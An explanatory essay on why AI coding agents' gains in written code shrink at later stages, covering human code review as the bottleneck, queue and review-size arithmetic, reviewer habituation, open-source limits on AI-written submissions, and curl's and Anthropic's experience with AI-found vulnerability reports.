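The study combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on who used its AI tools and when. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a developer who never did and who had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately. The matched developers also had similar activity in the preceding weeks, since people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period. The study then compared how each pair's output changed, using weeks 21 to 30 after adoption to measure the long-run effect.

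Commits rose 180% from the combined effects of code suggestions, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The number of projects that developers contributed to rose 50%, and releases rose 30%.

Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, to see how much of the rise in commits might reflect busy periods rather than AI. Adopting Docker was associated with a 23% long-run rise in commits. Even if Docker caused none of that rise, busy periods could explain only a small part of the effect they found for agents.

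The 180% and the 30% are not fully comparable. Each total adds estimates from separate groups of developers, including some who adopted code suggestions in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so the study gives no release figure for them and the 30% excludes them. Without them, the rise in commits is about 140%. The release figure also varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex.

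Release counts are also an imprecise measure of what users receive, because a team that publishes monthly may put twice as much into each release without publishing more often. This could explain some of the gap between commits and releases, in which case users are getting more than the 30% implies. The app store data suggest the opposite. New iPhone apps roughly doubled to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the share that received fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79% to 86%.

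### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Software passes through stages, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort such as reviewing, integrating and deciding what to ship. If the human effort stays fixed, each additional unit of input from the previous stage adds less output.

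How quickly it stops helping depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in a bicycle factory, where extra frames are useless without wheels. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The study's estimate is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

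If upstream output is multiplied by A while human effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight θ (theta) reflects how much the stage depends on upstream output rather than human effort, and ρ is no longer the load but a measure of curvature. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Taking equal weights purely as an illustration (θ = 0.5), doubling the upstream output gives

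[0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

or 21% more. If upstream output is unlimited, the first term vanishes and the result is 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. So the first doubling brings 21%, and everything beyond it, however much code the agents write, brings only another five percentage points.

The weight that best fits the study's data is 0.75, which predicts larger gains. Doubling the input to one stage then raises its output by 43%, and unlimited input raises it by at most 59%. But a pull request has to pass through two more stages, so the losses compound. In the study, pull requests rose by about 148% across all three kinds of tool. With the fitted values, the formula predicts that this increase would produce 50% more projects and 28% more releases, close to what the study measured. An unlimited supply of pull requests would raise releases by only 32%. If the model is right, these developers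 already have nearly all the benefit that more pull requests alone could bring.

That condition may well not hold. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have identified the true production process. They fitted two numbers to the results for code suggestions alone and assumed that both are the same at every stage. The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, it rises from 26% at an elasticity of 0.25 to 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75.

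The model also holds human effort fixed, whereas firms move people to where the work is, and it assumes that AI output is useless until a person has reviewed it. At the company that tried to double its output, about a third of requests had no human review, yet it still merged most requests. A firm can always remove this bottleneck by dropping the review, but then the problem becomes defects in released software instead of missing releases.

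The gap may have other explanations, too. Jellyfish suggests that developers spend some of the time they save on testing and old maintenance problems, which users might never notice as new features. The data also cover only public projects up to March 2026, so they miss most company software and the latest agents.

### What would loosen the constraint

DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether the fall-off is a fundamental limit of software engineering or a sign that organizations haven't adapted yet. Both are possible in the model, because its ceiling exists only while human effort stays fixed. With equal weights, doubling upstream output and raising human effort by half gives 68% more, compared with 21% if effort doesn't change. The same extra effort without the extra code would give 16%. Review hours therefore become more valuable as code becomes easier to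 produce, which is a good argument against cutting reviewers to pay for agents.

Better agents could write code that takes less effort to check, so that each review hour covers more of it. They could also take over later stages, and there is some evidence that they already do. Agents that work alone increased the number of pull requests by 72% but the number of commits by only 34%, probably because they assemble whole requests themselves. Gains from help with review or integration would have fewer human stages left to pass through than gains from writing code faster.

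A third possibility is to check less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which a person checks only the last output of an unbroken run of AI steps. In its example, a data scientist has AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report. She checks only the report, so having the AI also fetch the data adds no checking, but it makes the run more likely to fail. Putting a person in the middle of the run adds another check. The model implies that firms may gain little from better AI until it is reliable enough to reorganize the work around longer runs, and then gain a lot at once.

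The weak point is the assumption that the result of a long run takes no more effort to check than the result of a short one. This is plausible when a test can determine whether the result is right. It is much less plausible for a pull request, because a longer run usually leaves more code to read, or for a polished report, which can easily hide that the AI fetched the wrong data.

Review may not be the only bottleneck. O'Reilly's list of what holds up shipping also includes product decisions, compliance and release processes. A team that doubles its review capacity could still find its changes waiting for compliance approval.

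### Paying for delay or for reviewers

A manager deciding whether to add review hours has to compare their cost with the cost of waiting. By Little's law, the average number of open changes equals the number of change-weeks of delay that build up each week. If 24 changes are open on average, the team accumulates 24 change-weeks of delay every week.

Suppose, using invented prices, that a review hour costs $100 and a week's delay to an average change costs $200. At 48 arrivals and 50 hours a week, an average of 24 changes are open, so delay costs 24 × $200 = $4,800 a week. Eight more hours would cost $800 and bring the average time back to 0.1 weeks, with 4.8 changes open and $960 in delay costs. That would save $3,840 in delay costs, and the extra hours would save more than they cost as long as a week's delay costs more than about $42 per change.

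At 40 arrivals, the same eight hours would reduce the number of open items from 4 to 2.2 and save only about $360. Adding reviewers is therefore well worth the money for a team that is nearly at capacity, but not for one with time to spare.

The cost of a week's delay is hard to estimate. Delaying a fix for a fault that charges customers twice might cost thousands of dollars a day, and delaying a tidier variable name almost nothing, so an average is a poor guide to the cost of any one delay. A sensible team first reviews the changes that are most expensive to delay, which lowers the total cost even though the average wait stays about the same. Delay also creates work, because other people alter the same files while a change waits, and its author may have to redo part of it and ask for another review.

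Budgets tend to show the cost of agents more clearly than the cost of reviewing their work. At the company that doubled its output, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. At about 44 pull requests per developer, the April spending comes to roughly $19 per pull request, more than ten times the July cost. An hour of an engineer's time costs several times as much, so for most changes a full reading would still cost more than the agent.

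To keep up with 54.3 changes a week, the example team needs at least 4.3 more hours a week. To keep the average time at 0.1 weeks, it needs ten hours more than its arrivals require. That is 64.3 hours in total, or 14.3 more than it has. The calculation assumes that anyone can review anything, so one part-time hire may not be enough.

If each of five parts of the codebase has only one person who knows it, the team has five queues. With eight arrivals and ten hours a week in each, the average time is 1 ÷ (10 − 8) = 0.5 weeks, five times what the single-queue formula gives for the same total work and hours. Hiring a sixth person who knows none of the five parts doesn't shorten any of these queues at first. Suppose she has ten hours a week but needs two hours for each change, and her questions take up five hours of her colleagues' time. She adds five reviews a week, but her colleagues do five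 fewer. If she takes a quarter to learn the code, an overloaded team's backlog will have grown by another 56 changes by then.

Moving developers who already know the code from writing to reviewing works faster. In an interview with Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer recommends shifting people towards the late stages by retraining them or hiring for those jobs. He also suggests smaller teams, which have less to coordinate. But a smaller team has fewer people who know each part of the code, and Demirer says that AI can relieve bottlenecks except in processes that depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

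A new hire who also runs agents may not shorten the review queue, even after she learns the code. If she submits ten changes a week that each take an hour to review, and spends ten hours a week reviewing, she adds as much work to the queue as she removes.

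## Setting the size of a change and the pace of human review

The queue calculations assumed that a full reading takes an hour, but larger changes take longer to read. Faros found that pull requests were 154% larger on teams with high AI adoption. If the example team's changes grew by that much and reading time grew in proportion, each change would take about two and a half hours to read. The load would rise from 0.8 to 2.0 even if the number of requests stayed the same.

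A team can protect itself by limiting the size of a change, how fast people read it, or both. The usual advice is to review 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than about 500 lines an hour. The evidence doesn't justify such precise numbers.

### The Cisco study behind the usual limits

The numbers come from SmartBear, which sells a code review tool called Collaborator. For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 Cisco developers building a conferencing product reviewed every change before it entered the codebase, and the tool logged the lines, hours and defects for 2,500 reviews.

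The company's summary of the findings, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, judges reviews by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines, so the summary calls 200 a good limit and 400 the maximum. Density also fell as people read faster, so the summary advises staying below 400 to 500 lines an hour. Reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour, which gives a third rule that nobody should review for longer than that at a time. The summary adds that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes.

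The company had a product to sell, but the arithmetic is a bigger problem. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley noticed from the full chapter that reviewers found defects at a roughly steady rate, whatever the size of the review. At the chapter's expected rate of about 15 an hour, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, someone reading 500 finds 30, and someone reading 1,000 finds 15. Density falls with speed simply because the same number of defects is divided by more lines, so no particular speed marks the point where reading stops working.

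The average density in the study was 32 defects per thousand lines. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour, however fast they read, falls below that average at speeds above about 470 lines an hour (15 ÷ 0.032). The study's threshold was 450 lines an hour, above which 87% of reviews had below-average density. That threshold may therefore be little more than the speed at which a reviewer who finds defects at a steady rate falls below the average density.

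Slow reading can still be worthwhile. If reviewers find defects at a constant rate per hour, they find twice as many in 400 lines when they spend an hour on them instead of half an hour. But a team with a fixed number of review hours would find the same total whether it read a little code slowly or a lot of code quickly. The rate can't stay constant at the extremes, because reviewers who skim a change won't find faults that require understanding it.

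Conley reports other weaknesses. The tool's defect records were unreliable, so the researchers counted defects in the discussions of 300 randomly chosen reviews and found none in 61% of them. They defined a defect as any edit that would not have happened without the review, which could include a clearer variable name. The study had no control group, and nobody assigned review sizes at random, so the small reviews may have covered more difficult code.

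The Cisco figures are a reasonable first guess, but they come from one team twenty years ago, when people wrote all the code.

### Later research on size, delay and defects

Newer data support the idea that reviewers pay less attention to each file as a change grows. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 merged multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. The reductions compound, so the odds for a file in a 20-file request are roughly a quarter of those for a file in a five-file request. This is about what would happen if reviewers wrote the same number of comments however many files a request contained.

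Reviewers seem to check the files at the end of the list least well. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically by default. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. An author can reduce this problem with little effort by saying which file to read first.

Rahman and colleagues' results on defects are more surprising but less reliable. Files from requests that touched two or three files needed a later bug fix more than 60% of the time. The rate fell to 35% for ten-file requests and rose again to more than 59% for requests with more than 20 files. They suggest that a very small request may give the reviewer too little context, while a very large one is tiring to read.

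However, the researchers counted a file as faulty if the next pull request to change it included a commit that touched the file and had a word such as "fix" or "error" in its message. By this measure, 57% of the files were faulty, which is hard to believe. Small requests also often repair troublesome code, which tends to need another repair soon. The researchers warn against adopting ten files as an ideal size.

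*DeputyDev* (2025), an experiment with an AI review tool, found almost no relationship between the number of lines changed and review time. The correlations in its three groups were 0.004, 0.052 and 0.095, where 1 would mean that time rose exactly in line with size. Line counts are a poor measure of effort, since 2,000 generated lines may need only a glance. If review time included time in the queue, waiting could also have hidden differences in reading time.

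Another explanation is that people skim large changes. Appajodu and Boyapati describe this at Salesforce in *Scaling Code Reviews*. The volume of code there rose by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest requests levelled off or even fell. They took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with those requests. They give no figures for review time, and the article promotes a tool their company built, but any team can check its own records for the same pattern.

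### What reviewers say has changed

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill, gives the fullest account of reviewers' own experience. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot. Then, in July and August 2026, they surveyed a random sample of colleagues at the same company, and 2,590 responded. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there.

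The survey had two branches, so the results on review problems come from 638 to 905 people, and the comparisons with the time before AI-assisted coding come from about 240 to 320.

| Problem | Met it at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
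| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Among reviewers, 56% also felt more mentally drained by code review than before, while 24% disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

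The interviews help explain why. One developer asked an author why he hadn't done something differently and learned that the AI had written it that way and the author had left it. Another ended up coaching an author's agent through a series of comments and doing more of the work than the author. A third used to read experienced colleagues' changes lightly but now checks every change as carefully as he would an intern's, because he can't tell how closely the author looked at it. Some authors were in a hurry, and one reviewer said "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

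AI has improved some parts of review. Descriptions of changes lack context less often than before, probably because agents write them readily. Interviewees had complained that authors ignored their comments and that the same mistakes recurred, but survey respondents said both happened less often. The interviewees handled more reviews than most, and some worked on old code that AI tools handle badly, so a manager who listens only to her busiest reviewers may overestimate the problems.

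All of these figures are respondents' perceptions. Only 9% of the people invited took part, respondents judged for themselves what "too large" meant, and the comparisons rely on memories of how review used to be. Chen and Stratton measured behaviour and found that comments per change rose 38.6% after firms adopted agents. Both results can be right, since a reviewer can write more comments than before and still feel that a much larger change deserved a closer reading.

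The survey found no link between using AI for review and finding the volume of requests easier to handle. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty, most likely because reviewers turn to it when they are overloaded. Yet 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster, and 78% said it had made it better. Perhaps each review takes less time, but the growth in requests has outweighed the time saved. The comparison is also weak, because 82% of respondents had used AI for review, leaving few others to compare them with.

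Respondents also chose the two most helpful non-AI strategies from those they had used or seen. Expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it got the most votes (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%) and documenting unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%). Blocking pull requests over a certain size got only 11%, but few respondents had used or seen it. Among those who had, about 60% put it in their top two, compared with about two thirds for self-review. Newman and colleagues collected these ratings of helpfulness but did not test whether any of the strategies improved reviews.

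The older Cisco reviews hint that self-review works. In about 15% of them, the author had annotated the change for the reviewer beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. SmartBear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspected that the notes had steered reviewers away from problems, and the published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Conley's is more worrying with agents, because an agent can write fluent notes on a change that its human author has never read.

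Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, using the same questions for human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 58% said the size of a change affected their initial trust when AI had written it, compared with 45% when a person had. For AI-written requests, 44% would block the change if part of it remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, compared with 19% for human-written ones. Most also wanted more evidence before approving AI-written code. Records from GitHub suggest that people are often less strict in practice.

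### How people review agents' pull requests on GitHub

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them, or 61%. Among the 12,975 reviewed requests, AI tools alone commented on 7,625, both AI tools and people commented on 4,034, and people alone commented on 1,316. People therefore left recorded comments on 5,350 requests, about 16% of the total.

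Maintainers may still have read some of the rest. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, and the study counted even a silent approval as no review. People took a visible part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' requests and 30.8% of human-written ones in repositories that had both, so maintainers there were not ignoring agents in particular. Elsewhere, 74% of agents' requests had no recorded review. Many of those may come from small projects where whoever runs the agent also merges its work.

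The content of the comments differed more. In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written requests. A manager who measures scrutiny by counting comments will therefore include some that are only instructions to an AI tool.

Some requests were merged or closed too quickly for anyone to have read them after they were opened. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, used the same collection of requests and found that people merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex. The median Codex request was merged or closed about a minute after it was opened. It changed 63 lines, which would take seven or eight minutes to read at 500 lines an hour. Some users had probably already checked the work in Codex itself, but others may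 have merged it unread.

Whether light review did harm is a separate question. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the same agents' work with 4,027 human-written requests from repositories where agents also worked. It searched the added code for security smells, patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written directly into a program. It found at least one smell in 2.9% of agents' requests and 4.6% of people's.

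Claude Code looked much worse than the other agents, with smells in 9.5% of its requests. But its median request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so each request had far more code that could contain a smell. Its rate per line was only slightly above the human rate. A manager comparing agents with each other or with people therefore has to compare changes of similar size. When Kraishan did this for all five agents together, they differed from people only among the largest requests, where the agents did slightly better.

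The five agents also differed in how often people reverted their changes within 90 days. People reverted 6.1% of changes by Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another autonomous agent, compared with 11.5% of human-written changes. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each request changed most, so some may have undone a different change to the same file. People may also give agents the easier tasks.

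These results are reassuring about the faults that pattern matching can find, but pattern matching would not have found the discount code that expired at midnight in London. The data also end in July 2025, and today's agents are far more capable and take on larger tasks.

### Splitting and stacking

Suppose the online shop wants to sell gift cards, and an agent writes the feature as a single 1,200-line change. The developer could split it into three pull requests: one to store card balances, one for the rules on spending them, and one to add gift cards to the checkout page. Each has to leave the shop working when it is merged, and customers see nothing new until the third.

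If she submits them one after another, the second has to wait until someone has reviewed and merged the first. Stacking avoids this wait. She opens the second request against the first one's branch instead of the main version of the code, and the third against the second's. Each reviewer sees only what one layer adds, and the team can review all three at once, although it still merges them in order. If a reviewer asks for a change to the bottom layer, she has to carry it through the layers above. An agent can do most of that work, but reviewers may have to look at the upper layers again.

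One objection to splitting changes is that every request involves some work regardless of its size. A developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said he could produce five pull requests a day, but that handling the feedback and rerunning the builds held him back. Reviewers also have to work out what each request is for before they can judge it. Suppose this takes the example team's reviewers 10 minutes of the hour they spend on each change. Splitting every change into three would add 20 minutes per change, raising the total to 53 hours a week. The team has only 50 hours available, so its load would rise from 0.8 to about 1.07.

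Splitting only the ten largest changes each week would add 3.3 hours of review, bringing the load to 0.87. The team's 40 hours of ordinary review catch 2.4 faults a week, or one for every 16.7 hours. The ten largest changes contain one fault a week on average if they are no more fault-prone than the rest. To catch extra faults at the same rate per hour, splitting would have to raise the share detected in those changes from 60% to 80%. Large changes probably contain more faults than small ones, which would make this target easier to reach, but it is still demanding. Splitting every change as a matter of principle is hard to justify.

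The other objection is that reviewers who see a change in small pieces can miss errors in how the pieces fit together. If the gift card rules record balances in pence and the checkout page reads them as pounds, each request can look correct on its own. The high rate of later fixes among two- and three-file requests is consistent with this worry, though that evidence is weak. Another interviewee's team had several interdependent requests open at once, and nobody could be sure what merging one would do.

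A team can limit this risk by giving the whole stack to one reviewer and describing the overall aim in every request. It should also test the complete feature, in this case by buying something with a gift card, before customers can use it. Salesforce instead built a tool that leaves a large request whole but groups related changes from different files, so a reviewer can follow one idea at a time. This avoids the fixed overhead of extra requests. Appajodu and Boyapati report early adoption of the tool but no measured effect on faults.

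It is usually best to split a change by purpose. If an agent renames a function throughout the codebase and also alters what it does, the renaming might take up 900 lines and the new behaviour 40. If the agent submits these as separate requests, a reviewer can check the renaming quickly and spend most of their time on the 40 lines that could break something.

### Choosing a limit

A sensible starting limit for a change is the amount of code one person can read properly in an hour, perhaps about 400 lines of ordinary code, excluding generated files. Authors can plan around this limit, and an automatic check can apply it before a request reaches a reviewer, though Cisco's data don't prove that 400 is the right number. Authors should be able to exceed it if they explain why the change can't be split.

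The team can then replace the borrowed figure with its own. Reviewers already need to record their minutes on a sample of changes to calculate the review load. They can also note the size of each change and whether they had time to understand it. If they can review only 200 lines an hour in the payment system, the limit there should be about 200. It could take years for the count of escaped defects to show whether a new limit works, so the team will have to rely mainly on these records and its reviewers' judgement.

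A speed limit is more useful for planning than for supervising individuals. The Cisco reviewers' speeds varied widely, even among people reviewing the same code. A slow reviewer may be careful, unfamiliar with the code or answering email. But a manager who knows that a 1,000-line change needs two or three hours of review can schedule that time, preferably in separate sessions.

Size limits don't reduce the total amount of code to review. An agent can comply by submitting five small requests instead of one large one, so a team that is already overloaded also needs to limit how many requests it accepts.

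### Signs that reading has become a formality

Reviewers may grow less careful as they get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and the share of reviews asking for changes halved.

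Two findings count against the possibility that agents improved enough during those months to justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, and the requests had not become smaller. They also note that approval rates for human-written requests in the same repositories fell over the period. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because a review that approves a change usually contains fewer comments than one that asks for corrections. The study suggests that people were paying less attention, but it did not measure how many faults they missed.

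A manager can look in her own records for signs that reviewers may not be reading changes closely. The clearest is review time that stays the same as changes get larger, as happened at Salesforce. Another is an approval that comes sooner than anyone could have read the change, although she should first check whether the reviewer had already seen it elsewhere. Comments may cluster on the first few files, or consist mostly of instructions to an agent. One reviewer may approve a long run of changes without asking any questions. She can also ask the reviewer, a day or two after an approval, what the change was for.

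Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, and most are easy to fake once people know they are being watched. A manager who demands more comments will get them, whether or not reviewers read more carefully. If several signs appear together, the first thing to check is whether reviewers have enough time to read what they are approving.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's work, and giving long runs of approvals a second look. But people review unfamiliar files more slowly. A team could instead rotate people among the parts of the codebase they already know, or have a second person who knows the code read an occasional change from a long run of approvals.

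## Limiting what enters the queue

When reviewers lack the time to read what they approve, a team can send them less. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that an overloaded project has no other way to keep working. Letting the backlog grow doesn't help, because the code around a waiting contribution keeps changing until nobody can merge it, and by then its author may have lost interest. When Ronacher wrote, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests.

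Ronacher recommends two remedies that engineers use on overloaded systems. Backpressure slows down whoever is sending the work, and load shedding discards some of what they send. He doubts that throttling will be a lasting solution. In the British textile industry, faster weaving made yarn scarce, and faster spinning then made fibre scarce. He expects similar pressure to speed up whatever comes after writing code. But he also thinks that machines can't be responsible for code, and that the people who are responsible have to understand what they ship.

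### Who pays for a cheap submission

Writing a pull request used to take enough effort to discourage careless ones. Treude and Baltes report that the open-source project Ghostty, which makes a terminal program, introduced its contribution rules with a note that AI agents had removed this "natural effort-based backpressure".

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 survey of 239 people who review code, uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that passes to a reviewer when a change looks finished but its purpose, testing or owner is unclear. One respondent called it unfair and unsustainable to save the author ten minutes by taking an hour of the reviewer's time. This adds 50 minutes to the total work, although it appears as a gain in the author's own records.

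A company pays both the person who submits work and the person who reviews it, so it eventually has a reason to stop one from overloading the other. But an open-source maintainer can't charge strangers for the time spent reviewing their submissions. In a survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 25.9% called low-effort AI requests from newcomers a major problem.

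### From conditions to closed doors

The mildest restriction is to require authors to check and explain their work before anyone else looks at it. Before reviewing an AI-written request, 66.5% of respondents wanted its tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The survey paper also cites a study that found written AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI help, 74% required a person's involvement, and 51% required authors to disclose AI use.

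An agent can meet some of these conditions with almost no effort, including the clear description. Respondents judging AI-written requests from newcomers therefore gave more weight to things that are harder to fake. About 82% rated a professional response to feedback as highly influential, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. But a reviewer only learns how an author responds after starting the review. If the example team received 400 requests a week and spent five minutes screening each one, screening would take about 33 of its 50 hours. Conditions that a machine can check, such as passing tests, don't take up reviewers' time.

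A cap on open requests limits volume regardless of quality. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many requests a person without write access can have open at once, and exempt contributors they trust. The limit works well against one prolific account, but poorly against a hundred strangers who each open one request. A cap per agent is even weaker because anyone can start another agent, so a team should count each agent's requests against the person who runs it.

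Ghostty goes further and automatically closes requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Pi, an open-source coding agent, does the same with requests from anyone the project does not trust. Vouching saves time because a maintainer judges each person once instead of every request. But it does not limit how much a trusted person submits, so it offers little to a company, where everyone who can open a request is already an employee.

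Charging submitters gives them a reason to check their work first. Suppose, with invented prices, that a project pays $500 for a real vulnerability and that an AI-written report costs $1 to produce. The submitter gains on average by sending the report if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being right, even though the project may spend an hour on it. With a $25 deposit, forfeited if the report was wrong, that chance would have to exceed about 5%. A deposit works only if submitters can judge how likely they are to be right, and many believe whatever the model told them.

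An organization can limit submissions by delaying them, which takes submitters' time instead of their money. The Rust programming language project, which had 1,281 open pull requests at its last count, accepts code from language models only when the contributor has arranged it with the project beforehand. In the survey, 38.1% of respondents would ask a newcomer they suspected of a careless AI submission to discuss the issue before opening a pull request.

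Finally, a project can stop accepting outside code. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its own maintainers, and GitHub lets any project turn off pull requests. OpenAI accepts no outside code for its Codex agent, saying that writing the code is fairly easy with Codex itself. Outsiders can still help by describing problems. One proposal is for them to submit prompts that maintainers would refine and run, but Treude and Baltes found no project doing this. Maintainers would also have to pay for the agent and review its output.

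Projects in Treude and Baltes's review adopted restrictions more often than any other response. None of the 50 documents included a test of whether restrictions improved reviews, so it is unclear what Ghostty and Pi have gained or lost. The consequences are clearer for vulnerability reports, because one project has described them at every step.

### What happened when curl turned reports away

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with around 30 billion installations in phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years, and *The pressure* (2026) covers some of the hardest months. From April 2019, curl paid a bounty for real vulnerabilities. The scheme led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost just over $100,000.

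In earlier years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to work through more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability. Stenberg first tried milder measures, according to LWN, a Linux news site. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The half of AI policies that depend on disclosure may have the same problem wherever submitters can gain by lying.

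curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive. Stenberg decided against charging a fee, because international payments and refund disputes would have created more work and a fee might have kept out people with real findings. Reports dropped sharply. However, curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, to GitHub, which may have put people off. Money can't be the whole explanation for the earlier flood either, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw no similar rise.

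GitHub's reporting tools proved unsuitable, and curl returned to HackerOne in March without the bounty. The reports it received after that were much better. In an April post republished by API Evangelist (2026), Stenberg wrote that sloppy AI reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and nearly every report showed signs of AI use. By then, a ban on AI-assisted reports, which might have looked sensible in 2025, would have rejected nearly all the good ones.

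Better reports gave the curl team more work. By May, it was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. A false report needs no further work once someone has disproved it, but a real one needs a patch, a search for when the flaw first appeared, and a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. Conditions that screen out bad work can't protect a team that receives more good submissions than it can handle.

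The curl project closed its reporting channel for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026) describes the break in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts. One person emailed him a report anyway, which he ignored. The maintainers rested, reviewed neglected pull requests and worked on features again. Companies that pay for support kept their support during the break. No new ones signed up, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried.

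Some of the work had probably only been postponed. The September release fixed 9 vulnerabilities and the October one fixed 22, although the October release cycle was shorter. Better scanning tools may account for part of that increase. One of the 22 was among curl's worst flaws in years. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though only under conditions that were difficult to meet. A researcher at Anthropic reported it on 15 September. If she had found it on 1 July, a month would have passed before anyone read about it.

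Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public and has kept only serious ones private. Outsiders can now help judge reports and write fixes, as *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) and the posts before it explain. Stenberg hopes to spread the work over more people, though he accepts that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. curl has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

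On 5 November, soon after the new arrangement began, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed 5. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and the last had the facts backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Most of the findings were real problems, but no user had reported running into them. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this minor. By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years.

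### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's scanning of other people's code shows the same imbalance across hundreds of projects. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source software. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described security as limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, where the limit had previously been finding them. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

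Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, some at the maintainers' request. Even so, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

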